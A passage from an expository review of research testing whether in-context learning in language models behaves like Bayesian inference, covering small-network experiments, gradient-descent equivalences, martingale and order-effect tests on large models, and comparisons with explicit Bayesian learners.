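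2. **The task is familiar from training.** The right θ has a positive prior probability. Success on a rule from outside anything the training data could support would count against this. A new rule within a broad continuous family, like a new line among Lin and Lee's linear functions, would not.

3. **The input-output pairing is used.** Which output goes with which input affects the posterior. The contrary finding would be that a model gives the same answers after someone reassigns the labels, even with enough demonstrations to overcome any reasonable prior.

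4. **Order is irrelevant.** The product over demonstrations is the same in any order, a property called exchangeability. In Xie and colleagues' model it holds only approximately, because a little information passes across each delimiter. Large changes in a model's answers when the same demonstrations appear in a different order would contradict it.

5. **Description and demonstrations are evidence about the same latent task.** A clear description should therefore reduce the need for demonstrations, and a contrary one should take more demonstrations to overcome. If irrelevant or misleading descriptions helped as much as accurate ones, or if the two parts of the prompt affected the model through unconnected routes, this assumption would be in trouble.

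6. **The model's output follows the distribution of its training text.** Without this, a theorem about the training distribution implies nothing about the model. Systematic errors after prompts, in a base model that predicts ordinary text well, would count against it. Instruction-trained models depart from the assumption by design.

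## Experiments on small models trained from scratch

Nobody can list all the tasks in a large language model's training text, so when the model follows an unusual rule, researchers can't tell whether that rule appeared there. They avoid this problem by training small networks from scratch on data they generate themselves. They then know which tasks were in training, and if the tasks are simple enough, they can also calculate what an ideal Bayesian reasoner would predict. This lets them test the assumption that the task in a prompt is one the model was trained on.

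### Five latent tasks in artificial text

Xie and colleagues built a dataset of this kind, called GINC, to go with their theorem about hidden Markov models. Its 1,000 documents contain about 10 million meaningless tokens in total, and each document comes from one of five latent tasks. The researchers trained transformers and LSTMs (an older type of network that reads one token at a time and keeps a running memory) to predict the next token, then gave the models prompts with 0 to 64 demonstrations. The correct answer was always the most probable token under the prompt's task, so a perfect predictor would score 100%. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the demonstrations, as the theorem predicts.

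The table shows accuracy with 64 demonstrations of ten tokens each, for vocabularies of 50 and 150 tokens. The loss measures prediction error on ordinary documents with the 50-token vocabulary.

| Network | Weights | Loss | Accuracy, 50 tokens | Accuracy, 150 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 29 million | 1.50 | 60.2% | 92.8% |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 85 million | 1.33 | 81.2% | 98.4% |
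| Transformer, 16 layers | 115 million | 1.33 | 84.7% | 98.1% |
| LSTM | 28 million | 1.35 | 95.8% | 99.2% |

Xie and colleagues emphasise that the 16-layer transformer beat the 12-layer one although their losses were equal. That comparison is weak, because the error margins overlap and the 12-layer model is slightly ahead with 150 tokens. The LSTM is a better example, because it fits the documents slightly worse than the 12-layer transformer but is almost 15 points more accurate on prompts with a 50-token vocabulary. These results suggest that a good average fit is a poor substitute for the exact fit the theorem assumes.

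In-context learning failed in three variants of the experiment. When all the training documents came from a single latent task, extra demonstrations did not help. They also did not help when the documents had random transitions, so that every pair of adjacent tokens occurred but no latent task generated the text. These two failures indicate that the network needs training text in which inferring the task helps it predict the next token. In the third variant, the training was normal but the prompts came from five new, randomly generated tasks, and the network could not do them. The familiarity assumption predicts this failure, although training that only requires telling five tasks apart does little to encourage a more general ability.

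Xie and colleagues took ten sets of four demonstrations and tested the 4-layer transformer on all 24 orders of each set. Accuracy differed by 10 to 40 percentage points between orders of the same set. In their theory, order should matter only a little, but this network also had the worst fit to the training text, so the differences may arise because it approximates the ideal predictor poorly.

### Functions that were not in training

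In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) used no text. In their main experiment, each task was a linear regression with a list w of 20 numerical weights. They trained a transformer on prompts made of demonstrations, drawing a new w from a bell-shaped distribution for each prompt, and tested it on prompts with newly drawn weights.

Twenty demonstrations without noise are enough to determine w, so least squares, the standard method of fitting a linear function, then makes no error. The transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 demonstrations and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always answering zero gives about 1.

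Garg and colleagues calculated that if the network had simply picked the nearest of the 32 million weight lists it saw in training, its error would have been at least about 0.2. They also trained a network on only 10,000 different lists, the best of which would give an error of about 0.5. This network did roughly as well as the original.

The main result is compatible with the familiarity assumption, because a bell-shaped distribution gives every list some prior density. For noise-free data of this kind, the least-squares answer is also the Bayesian one. The network trained on 10,000 lists is harder to explain under that assumption, because its training distribution gave every other list zero probability.

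Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, studied this case systematically. They used tasks with eight weights and noisy outputs, and varied the number of training tasks up to about a million. They compared each transformer with two ideal predictors. The first knows the list of training tasks and averages over them:

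ŵ = Σ w⁽ⁱ⁾ × exp(−Eᵢ / 2σ²) / Σ exp(−Eᵢ / 2σ²), with both sums over all training tasks i

Eᵢ is the total squared error of training task i on the demonstrations, and σ² is the variance of the noise. No predictor can do better than the first on the training distribution. The second predictor is ridge regression, a form of least squares that pulls the estimate towards zero. It is the best predictor when tasks come from the whole bell-shaped distribution.

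Ridge regression and the predictor whose prior covers only the training tasks behave very differently on a new task. Suppose each task is a single slope, training contained only the slopes 2 and −1, and σ² is 0.25. The demonstrations follow a slope of 1. After one demonstration with x = 1 and y = 1, the predictor limited to the training tasks gives slope 2 a weight of 0.998 and estimates a slope of 1.99, while ridge regression estimates 0.80. After ten such demonstrations, ridge regression estimates 0.98, while the other predictor gives the wrong slope of 2 even more weight.

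With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers behaved like the predictor that uses the list of training tasks, and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, they moved towards ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues then trained for longer without adding tasks. Up to a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (roughly 16,000 and 33,000), longer training favoured the list, as expected, because using it lowers the training loss. Above the threshold, longer training brought the networks closer to ridge regression, even though using the list would have given a lower training loss.

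One possible explanation is that a network can't store thousands of tasks precisely and so stores a blurred version of each. Raventós and colleagues tested this with a predictor that replaced each training task with a small cloud of tasks, whose width they chose to work best on new tasks. The transformer still outperformed it. The threshold number of tasks was lower for a smaller network, between 2¹¹ and 2¹², and roughly doubled each time the number of weights per task doubled.

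"Non-Bayesian" in their title is relative to the training tasks. Ridge regression is also a Bayesian predictor, but its prior is broader than the list of training tasks. The experiment therefore counts against the idea that a model's prior consists of exactly the tasks it was trained on. It doesn't show that a network can learn a different kind of task in context, because every new task was still a linear function. The result also makes the failure of GINC-trained networks on new tasks look less general, since five tasks may have been too few.

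### Demonstrations as training data

Least squares and ridge regression are methods for fitting a model to data. A network whose predictions match theirs might therefore be fitting a small model of its own to the demonstrations as it processes the prompt. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) showed in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* that one simplified transformer layer can carry out a step of this fitting.

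Gradient descent is the standard way to train a network. It changes the weights by a small step in the direction that reduces the error fastest. For a linear model with weights W and N demonstrations, the squared error is

L(W) = (1/2N) × Σ ‖W xᵢ − yᵢ‖²

and one step of size η changes the weights by

ΔW = −(η/N) × Σ (W xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢᵀ

If W starts at zero, the new weights are (η/N) × Σ yᵢ xᵢᵀ, and the prediction for a query x is

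ŷ = (η/N) × Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

Now take an attention layer, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in the input. Each demonstration supplies a *value* vᵢ and a *key* kᵢ, and the final position supplies a query vector q. Standard attention passes the matches between keys and q through a function called softmax, which turns them into positive weights that add up to 1. Linear attention leaves this out, so its output is

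c × Σ vᵢ (kᵢ · q)

Setting vᵢ = yᵢ, kᵢ = xᵢ, q = x and c = η/N makes the attention output identical to the prediction after one gradient step. For example, suppose the demonstrations are 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, the query is 3, and η is 0.2. The gradient step gives W = 0.1 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 1, so the prediction is 3. Attention also gives 0.1 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 3. The right answer is 6, and a second step would bring the prediction to 4.5.

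The construction shows that suitable weights exist. Von Oswald and colleagues tested whether training produces them by training a single linear-attention layer on regression tasks. The layer's predictions almost exactly matched those of one gradient step with the best step size, and its weights matched the construction after a simple rescaling. On inputs larger than those in training, the layer and the gradient step went wrong in the same way.

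Deeper networks did better than ordinary gradient descent with one step per layer, and matched a variant that also transforms the inputs at each step. The match was less close with softmax attention. The construction requires x and y to be in the same token. When von Oswald and colleagues supplied them in separate tokens, the first layer of a two-layer network appeared to learn to copy them into one token, and the network then matched a single gradient step.

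This account is partly compatible with the Bayesian one. Enough gradient steps on the ridge-regression objective lead to the ridge solution, which is the Bayesian prediction for a Gaussian prior. Gradient descent would then be how a network reaches the Bayesian answer. The two accounts give different predictions when the network takes only a few steps, or when the ideal prior is a short list of tasks.

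### Whether real language models do this

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, extended the idea to pretrained language models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights. If softmax is ignored, the attention output splits into a part that would be there without demonstrations and a part that they add:

(W₀ + ΔW) q, where ΔW = Σ vᵢ kᵢᵀ, summed over the demonstration tokens

The added part has the form of a weight update, and Dai and colleagues call the process implicit fine-tuning. They compared it with real fine-tuning on the same demonstrations, across six classification datasets. On average, in-context learning with the smaller model correctly answered 86% of the queries whose answers fine-tuning had corrected.

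On the SST-2 film reviews, the overlap was 91.8%, but a high overlap was likely in any case because in-context learning got 92.7% of all the queries right. Fine-tuning on the same examples got only 73.9% right. This gap casts some doubt on the claim that in-context learning is an implicit form of fine-tuning.

Dai and colleagues also measured whether demonstrations and fine-tuning changed the attention outputs in similar directions. The average similarity for the smaller model was 0.19, against almost zero for random changes. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) showed that the measure rescales the vectors before subtracting them, which alone can give two unrelated random changes a similarity of 0.25. Without the rescaling, the average fell to 0.10, and untrained networks, which cannot learn in context, scored about as high as trained ones.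 On a corrected measure of changes in attention weights, the trained network did better than untrained ones on three of five datasets, so some resemblance may remain.

In-context learning also differs structurally from fine-tuning, where the update to a layer depends on error signals from later layers. Demonstrations can affect a layer only through earlier layers. Deutch and colleagues devised a form of gradient descent with this same restriction, which raised the average similarity from 0.10 to 0.17, still a low value.

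Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) argue in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* that the regression experiments support the claim that some transformer weights can carry out gradient descent, but not the claim that ordinary pretraining produces such weights. Their reason is that the networks in those experiments were trained directly on lists of demonstrations for a single family of tasks.

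Shen and colleagues also object that, at the size of LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, the construction of von Oswald and colleagues would require key and query matrices that are over 99.99% zeros, while the real matrices are much denser. But the construction fixes only the product of those matrices, and two dense matrices can have a sparse product. Their objection about order is stronger. Gradient descent on all the demonstrations at once averages over them, so their order cannot matter, but LLaMA-7B's output probabilities changed when Shen and colleagues reordered eight demonstrations. This rules out an exact equivalence with that form of gradient descent, though updating on one demonstration at a time, as Dai and colleagues did, does depend on order. Shen and colleagues conclude that the equivalence is still an open hypothesis.

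### What an equivalence with a weight update establishes

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved a more general equivalence that doesn't require dropping softmax. In a transformer block, the attention output goes into a small network whose first operation is to multiply it by a weight matrix W. Let a be the attention output at the query without the demonstrations, and a + δ the output with them. The aim is to find a change in W that has the same effect as the demonstrations:

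(W + ΔW) a = W (a + δ)

The smallest change that works is

ΔW = W δ aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Multiplying ΔW by a gives W δ, because aᵀa = ‖a‖². With single numbers, if W = 5, a = 2 and δ = 1, then ΔW = 2.5, so (W + ΔW)a = 7.5 × 2 and W(a + δ) = 5 × 3, which both equal 15. Dherin and colleagues extended the result to many layers and checked it in a ten-layer transformer. The model's outputs with the demonstrations matched its outputs with changed weights and no demonstrations to about one part in a million.

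The equivalence shows that a prompt can have the same effect as a weight change while the weights stay fixed. It does not show that the network calculates such a change, and Dherin and colleagues state that the hardware never does. It also does not show that the change is a sensible response to the demonstrations, since the equivalence also holds for untrained networks and for prompts that contain no task. Dherin and colleagues can write the successive changes as gradient descent, but they point out that this is possible for any sequence of added updates. Like P(y | C, x), the equivalence holds for every network with the right structure, so it cannot explain why only some of them learn from demonstrations.

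The update ΔW also generally differs between queries, whereas a fine-tuned model uses the same weights for all of them. Dherin and colleagues fit a single update to as many as 100 queries and applied it to new ones with little error, but only in a one-layer network trained on linear regression. In the same kind of task, they found that the implicit updates pointed in much the same direction as real fine-tuning updates. This comparison is better evidence for the learning account than the identity is, because the directions could have differed.

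### Why a network memorises or generalises

Raventós and colleagues left open why a network would settle on a strategy with a higher training loss than necessary. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, propose that training trades loss against complexity. They describe networks in terms of two Bayesian predictors, the *memorising predictor* M, whose prior covers only the tasks seen in training, and the *generalising predictor* G, whose prior covers the full distribution from which those tasks came.

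They tested this in three settings:

- **Balls and urns.** Each task is an urn with fixed proportions of several types of ball, and the network predicts the next draw. M averages over the urns from training. G uses the frequencies in the draws so far, with a small correction for types that have rarely appeared.
- **Linear regression.** M and G are the two ideal predictors that Raventós and colleagues used.
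- **Classification.** The network sees noisy items with labels of 0 or 1, followed by a noisy copy of one item whose label it must supply. M relies on labels stored during training, and G looks for the matching item in the context.

In all three settings, networks trained on few tasks behaved like M, and those trained on many behaved like G. Networks trained on an intermediate number generalised at first, then switched to memorising as training continued.

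Wurgaft and colleagues explain this by applying Bayes' rule to the strategies themselves. The network's prediction is a weighted average, σ(η) × M + (1 − σ(η)) × G, where σ(η) = 1 / (1 + e^(−η)). If η is 0 the two count equally, and if it is −3 the memorising predictor has a weight of about 5%. The value of η depends on the amount of training N and the number of training tasks D:

η = γ × N^(1−α) × ΔL(D) − log 2 × (K_M(D)^β − K_G(D)^β)

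ΔL is G's loss on the training tasks minus M's. K_M and K_G are the predictors' complexities, which Wurgaft and colleagues estimated by compressing the code and data needed to run each one. M has to store every task, so K_M grows with D. Early in training, the complexity term dominates and the network generalises. As N grows, M's advantage in loss accumulates and can eventually outweigh its complexity. This takes far longer with many tasks because M is more complex.

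Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the only free parameters, the constants α, β and γ, to the outputs of some trained networks and then predicted the outputs of others, without looking at any weights. Averaged over many variations in network width, context length and task size, the fit reached an R² of 0.97 for regression (1 would be perfect), 92% agreement for classification, and a rank correlation of 0.97 for balls and urns. The formula also correctly predicted that the time before a network switches to memorising grows more than proportionally with the number of tasks, although the last switches they observed came later than predicted.

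This account casts doubt on the threshold that Raventós and colleagues reported. In the urn setting, networks trained on many tasks still shifted slowly towards memorising, so the threshold may only mark where the shift becomes too slow to notice. However, Raventós and colleagues saw no such shift in runs four times as long as their standard ones.

The formula fits closely with only three parameters, and removing the assumptions behind it made the fit worse. But Wurgaft and colleagues fitted outputs only on sequences from the training tasks, so the figures do not measure how well the formula predicts behaviour on new tasks. This limitation matters most for the familiarity assumption. Wurgaft and colleagues also chose settings in which two predictors account for nearly all of the models' behaviour.

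Wurgaft and colleagues argue that the useful question is under which assumptions in-context learning is Bayesian. Their account would be hard to refute if they could choose any assumptions they liked, but they largely avoid this problem by tying the preference for each strategy to its loss and compressed size.

### Two tasks in one context

Other experiments test the assumption that a single task governs the prompt. Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Sticks*, trained small transformers on linear functions and on quadratic ones (weighted sums of squared inputs), but never on both in the same sequence. They then tested the models on prompts with up to 20 linear demonstrations, followed by up to 20 quadratic ones and a quadratic query. The error generally rose with the number of linear demonstrations. Adding quadratic demonstrations reduced it, but each helped less than the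 one before.

An ideal reasoner trained only on single-task sequences would also treat the whole prompt as evidence about one task, so the Bayesian account predicts some interference. The result supports the assumption that these networks treat a prompt as a single task, and it shows that doing so hurts performance when the prompt contains two. Rød and colleagues did not compare the networks with an exact predictor, so it is unclear whether the networks showed more interference than an ideal reasoner would.

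Networks trained on linear functions first and quadratic ones afterwards recovered fastest when the prompt switched from linear to quadratic functions, and networks trained on a random mixture recovered least. However, the first group did much worse when the prompt switched from quadratic to linear, which Rød and colleagues interpret as a sign that these networks had partly forgotten linear functions. If so, linear demonstrations may have distracted them less, and their fast recovery would not show a general ability to switch tasks.

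*Multimodal Task Interference* (2026) studies this question in large models that accept images as well as text. It defines interference as the relative drop in performance when the earlier turns of a conversation come from another task rather than the target task. This controls for the presence of a conversation history. But turns from the target task also serve as demonstrations, so part of the drop may come from losing those demonstrations rather than from harm caused by the other task.

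### From invented data to natural text

Experiments on small models can show that a mechanism is possible and which features of the training data it needs, but not how common it is in models trained on natural text. Raventós and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to divide a text corpus into tasks or measure their diversity, so a threshold of about 16,000 linear functions has no known equivalent for web text. Most of these networks were also trained on the same kind of prompts they were later tested on. The GINC networks were trained on continuous documents, which is closer to ordinary pretraining, but those documents were generated by a process far simpler than human writing.

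The numeric labels in invented regression tasks also lack the associations that words like "positive" and "negative" have from millions of sentences. A network that learns a new linear function from 20 examples has no such associations to overcome, so its success is weak evidence about whether a language model would accept flipped sentiment labels. None of these prompts contained an instruction in words, so the experiments did not test the assumption that descriptions and demonstrations are evidence about the same task.

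## Tests of large models against the rules of probability

Nobody knows the prior of a large language model, so researchers can't calculate the ideal prediction as they can for a small one. But some consequences of Bayes' rule hold for every prior. If the demonstrations are independent draws from one task, their order should not affect a Bayesian prediction, and adding examples sampled from the predictor's own predictions should not change the prediction on average. Researchers can check both properties using only a model's outputs.

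### Exchangeability and the martingale property

A sequence is *exchangeable* if every reordering of it has the same joint probability. If coin flips are exchangeable, head-head-tail is as probable as tail-head-head, because the probability depends only on the number of heads and tails. In a prompt, the items being reordered are whole demonstrations, so each label moves with its input.

De Finetti's theorem connects exchangeability to Bayesian inference. If a sequence is exchangeable at every length, its probabilities are the same as if someone had drawn a hidden θ from a prior and then drawn every item independently given θ. For coin flips, θ is the long-run share of heads. A transformer with exchangeable predictions would therefore predict as a Bayesian does, however it computed those predictions. The prior is a mathematical description of them and need not be stored in the network. But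 *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) points out that the theorem applies to a transformer only if its predictions are exchangeable.

Exchangeability implies the *martingale property*: a forecast must not shift, on average, when the model first fills in missing data with its own samples. Take a coin of unknown bias, a uniform prior, and three heads in four flips. The Bayesian forecast of heads is (3 + 1) / (4 + 2) = 2/3. Now let the reasoner imagine a fifth flip, using that forecast. An imagined head would raise the forecast to 5/7 and an imagined tail would lower it to 4/7, so the average is

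2/3 × 5/7 + 1/3 × 4/7 = 2/3

Compare a predictor that gives half its weight to the share of heads so far and half to the last flip. If the last flip was the tail, its forecast is 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.375. An imagined head would move this to 0.9 and an imagined tail to 0.3, and the average is

0.375 × 0.9 + 0.625 × 0.3 = 0.525

The forecast has risen by 15 percentage points without any new information about the coin. This predictor also violates exchangeability, because its forecast would have been 0.875 if the tail had come first.

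For any language model, the chain rule makes the average over imagined fifth flips equal to the model's forecast for the sixth flip. The martingale property also requires the fifth and sixth flips to have the same forecast, but the second predictor gives 0.375 for the fifth and 0.525 for the sixth.

A predictor can have the martingale property without being exchangeable. Suppose a predictor's probability of heads starts at 0.5 and moves a fifth of the way towards 1 after each head and towards 0 after each tail. Its forecast is 0.48 after a head and then a tail, but 0.52 after a tail and then a head, so order matters. Yet if the flips are sampled from its own forecasts, its forecast stays the same on average. Passing the martingale test is therefore weaker evidence for exchangeability than failing it is against exchangeability.

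A model that fails these tests may still be doing Bayesian inference, because the tests can refute only the combination of Bayesian inference and the assumption that order is irrelevant. Someone who believes that a coin's bias changes over time, for example, should give recent flips more weight, and can do so by Bayes' rule. The hidden Markov model of Xie and colleagues is also only approximately exchangeable.

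### Coin flips, numbers and patients

In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) applied the martingale test to Llama 2 and Mistral (7 billion weights each), two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They give the example of a drug company that has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and asks a language model to generate the rest. If the model's forecasts drift as it generates these results, the drift could affect the company's decision to stop or continue the trial.

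Their experiments used three kinds of artificial data:

- **Coin flips**, with a probability of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 for the outcome "1".
- **Numbers** from a bell-shaped distribution with a variance of 1 and a mean of −1, 0 or 1.
- **Patient records** in words, in which a disease has a probability of 0.7 for patients with fever and 0.3 for the others.

The prompts stated that the observations were independent and identically distributed, so the models had no reason to treat order as informative. In the first two experiments, each prompt contained 20, 50 or 100 observations, and Falck and colleagues had the model continue it 200 times, shuffling the observations between runs. From the generated values z they calculated two statistics:

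T₁ = average of the first half − average of the second half

T₂ = average of (zᵢ₊₁ − zᵢ₊ₖ) × zᵢ

T₁ detects drift, and T₂ detects some kinds of dependence between neighbours, such as when a 1 makes another 1 more likely immediately afterwards than k steps later. Both should be zero on average. Finite samples vary, so Falck and colleagues ran the same procedure on a Bayesian predictor with a uniform prior and treated values outside its 95% range as violations. With 50 observed flips, a prior strongly tilted to one side gave almost the same range, so a different prior would not explain a clear failure.

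With 50 observed flips and 25 generated ones, most models stayed within the range. GPT-4 was the main exception, failing for two of the three coins. Violations were more frequent when the models generated 100 flips. In another run, with 100 observed flips and 1,000 generated ones, Llama 2 and Mistral drifted steadily towards producing more 1s.

The models did worse on the numbers. With a mean of −1, 100 observations and 50 generated values, every model except GPT-3.5 violated the martingale property. GPT-3.5's values had a variance of 0.71, which is too low for a Bayesian with the right model of the data, because the prompt gave the variance as 1 and uncertainty about the mean can only add to that. With a mean of 0, the models often passed the martingale test when the continuations were short. On the patient records, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both deviated from the Bayesian reference.

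Falck and colleagues also tested whether the models' uncertainty shrinks at the Bayesian rate as they see more data. Some uncertainty about the next flip always remains, because the flip is random, but uncertainty about the coin's bias should fall roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as many flips should halve it. They measured uncertainty about the bias by calculating the share of 1s in each continuation and taking the interquartile range of these shares (the width of the middle half). For a fair coin, Mistral and the larger GPT-3 came close to the Bayesian rate, while the uncertainty of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 shrank too slowly. GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when it had few observations. A strong prior near 0.5 could explain that overconfidence but not the results with more data, where its uncertainty should have stayed small and was instead too large.

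Falck and colleagues conclude that they have falsified the hypothesis that in-context learning in these models is Bayesian. They are right about the exact hypothesis, but the evidence from long continuations is weaker because small errors accumulate. A model with a 1% chance of a lapse at each step has a 63% chance of at least one lapse in 100 steps. They recognise this problem and rely mainly on short continuations. The failures on numbers and patient records in short continuations are therefore the strongest evidence against the hypothesis, although a number takes several tokens, which makes that task harder for reasons unrelated to Bayes' rule.

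GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were the only instruction-trained models in the comparison, and they generally did worst. This fits the expectation that instruction training moves a model away from the distribution of its training text. Fine-tuning the small GPT-3 on similar artificial data brought it closer to satisfying the martingale property, though it still failed some checks.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, moved the test from generating random numbers, an unusual use of a language model, to answering multiple-choice questions. They had Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B answer the same question many times in a row, with the earlier answers left in the context. When Llama answered a commonsense question, the average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Beginning the sequence with five independently drawn answers from the same model reduced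 the drift.

Kim and colleagues suggest that the model has a coherent belief which it can't access immediately, but their own accuracy figures cast doubt on this. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, Llama answered 78.0% correctly when asked once. After its answers drifted, the stable long-run distribution without the five initial answers was right only 50.0% of the time. A simpler explanation for the stability is that a context full of earlier answers encourages more answers in the same proportions.

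### Order effects from 2021 to the present

Users are more likely to notice order effects when rearranging the same demonstrations changes the answer. Two papers from 2021 made this problem well known. According to Falck and colleagues, Lu and colleagues showed in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* that order alone could move text classification accuracy from state-of-the-art to chance, and Zhao and colleagues showed in *Calibrate Before Use* that predictions also depended on the prompt's format. The small networks that Xie and colleagues trained on GINC had similar swings in accuracy.

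More recent measurements find smaller effects. *Order Matters* (2025) tested models that included Gemma-3-27B and GPT-5-nano. The average variation in their scores was 0.0197 when the demonstrations were reordered and 0.0225 when different ones were chosen. Larger models were generally steadier, but GPT-5-nano was more sensitive to order than the other small models. It is a small model from 2025, so the result may not carry over to the strongest current systems.

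The small gap between the two averages is a bigger problem for the Bayesian account than their size. Replacing demonstrations changes the evidence, so it should change a Bayesian prediction, while reordering them adds no evidence. Yet replacing them had only about 14% more effect than reordering them. The difference was 9% in classification and 46% in open-ended generation.

Larger models also seem to follow other rules of probability better. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) measured how base models from five families changed the probabilities they gave to statements when the prompt supplied evidence. Larger and more capable models updated these probabilities more consistently with Bayes' theorem.

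### What an order effect costs

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that large models violate exchangeability and measure how much the violations add to *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. If the data follow a Bayesian reference prediction b and the model predicts q, the model's expected extra loss at each step is the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(b‖q).

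Now suppose the same demonstrations can stand in several orders g, with model predictions q_g and an average prediction q̄. Chlon and colleagues prove that

average of KL(b‖q_g) over the orders = KL(b‖q̄) + J

where J is never negative. The first term on the right is the cost that would remain if one averaged the predictions over all orders. J is the extra cost of using a single order, and it is zero if order has no effect.

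For example, suppose the Bayesian forecast of heads is 0.5, and a model forecasts 0.6 under one order and 0.4 under another. The average of the model's forecasts equals the Bayesian forecast, so the first term is zero. Under each order, the expected loss is 0.029 bits higher than the Bayesian forecast's, so J is 0.029. A 20-percentage-point difference between orders therefore looks small when measured in bits.

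Chlon and colleagues tested two sizes of Qwen2.5 on sequences of symbols and on noisy linear regression with digits as outputs. The table gives the extra log loss per prediction.

| Task | Examples in the prompt | Qwen2.5-7B (bits) | Qwen2.5-14B (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two symbols | 256 | 0.020 | 0.011 |
| Four symbols | 256 | 0.039 | 0.022 |
| Regression, one input | 25 | 0.388 | 0.309 |
| Regression, one input | 100 | 0.131 | 0.160 |
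| Regression, two inputs | 25 | 0.669 | 0.761 |
| Regression, two inputs | 100 | 0.318 | 0.325 |

For the symbol tasks, each prediction was first mixed with 1% of a uniform guess, which limits the penalty for overconfidence. After 256 examples, the 7B model's two-symbol result corresponds to an average error of about four percentage points in each symbol's probability. The regression losses are much larger, and the bigger model was not consistently better.

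A low loss might only show that the models track frequencies. To test this, Chlon and colleagues compared them with a rule that sets each symbol's probability to its observed frequency. After four examples of the two-symbol task, the order-averaged predictions of the 7B model were 0.134 bits closer to the Bayesian reference than to this rule, but after 256 examples the difference had vanished. However, the frequency rule gives zero probability to any symbol that hasn't appeared yet, which makes it easy to beat on short sequences. When the researchers added one to every count, the differences became small and varied in direction, as they expected, because this adjustment gives the Bayesian prediction for a uniform prior. The comparison shows that the models give some probability to symbols that haven't appeared, but many non-Bayesian rules would do that too.

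Chlon and colleagues trace the order effects to *positional encoding*, the information a transformer receives about each token's place in the sequence. They restarted the position numbers in Qwen2.5-7B at the beginning of every demonstration. On a task where order was irrelevant, this reduced the variance of the predictions across orders by a factor of about 21, while the log loss rose slightly, from 0.616 to 0.636. On a task where the first demonstration had a special meaning, the loss rose from 0.124 to 0.660. Removing position information altogether would therefore be a poor remedy, because the model needs it when order matters.

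They also trained small transformers from scratch with different positional encodings. Without any encoding, the order effect disappeared up to rounding error. But these networks combined their tokens in a way that ignores order, so without an encoding their output could not have depended on order. An ordinary language model processes each token without access to later ones, which can reveal order even without positional encodings. The intervention on Qwen is therefore better evidence that the encoding causes much of the effect in a real model.

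Theories of in-context learning as Bayesian inference claim that a model's prediction for a particular prompt is a posterior predictive. "Bayesian in expectation" is a weaker claim. Chlon and colleagues show that predictions on some simple tasks are close to a Bayesian reference in log loss, and they agree that exact equivalence fails. Any accurate predictor of coin flips will end up near the Bayesian forecast after enough flips, whatever method it uses. Order effects that barely change log loss can also change a decision, since a shift from 0.51 to 0.49 reverses the answer.

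The weaker claim is still useful because it can be measured and could turn out false. It also limits how large persistent order effects can be, since a model with a low average loss can't keep giving very different predictions for different orders. On natural-language benchmarks, however, Chlon and colleagues have no Bayesian reference, so they can estimate J but not how close the model comes to a Bayesian prediction.

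### Comparisons with explicit learners

A more direct approach is to run a known learning method on the same data and compare its predictions with the model's. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) did this in *BayesBench*, using 100 coin flips and seven instruction-trained models of 3 to 70 billion weights, including the two sizes of Qwen2.5 that Chlon and colleagues used. They compared the models' predictions with the Bayesian forecast for a uniform prior, (heads + 1) / (flips + 2).

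The models' probabilities usually moved in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Smaller models stayed too close to 0.5, while larger ones often went too far towards 0 or 1. The prompts included running totals of heads and tails, so poor counting can't be the main explanation, but the wording of the task may be. Chlon and colleagues scored the next symbol in a bare sequence, whereas Samanta and colleagues asked a chat model to predict the next flip. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, always answering "heads" is right more often than answering it 75% of the time, so training that rewards correct answers could push a model towards 0 or 1.

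How the coin flips were divided into messages also affected the forecasts. The smallest Qwen model differed from the Bayesian forecast by an average of 26.4 percentage points with one flip per message, 15.3 with ten flips per message, and 18.2 with all 100 flips in one message. Message boundaries carry no information about a coin, so this is another example of irrelevant features of a prompt changing the prediction.

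In a second task, Samanta and colleagues gave the models a user's film ratings and descriptions of four types of user. Larger models were better at identifying the user's type, but this didn't reliably make them better at predicting the user's rating of another film. In the posterior predictive formula, the prediction follows directly from the inference about type. The reference against which the models were compared had fuller information about each type, so some shortfall was unavoidable, but the result suggests that a model can infer a latent variable without making full use of it.

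Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2025, *AutoElicit*) tried to extract a model's prior and posterior and check whether Bayes' rule connects them. They asked GPT-3.5-turbo to act as a linear model for a medical prediction task, collected its predictions on random inputs without demonstrations, and fitted linear weights to those predictions. They repeated this with many rewordings of the instruction and took the resulting distribution of weights as the prior. Doing the same with 25 demonstrations in the prompt gave the model's posterior. They then used standard Bayesian software to update the extracted prior on those demonstrations, and compared the result with the model's posterior.

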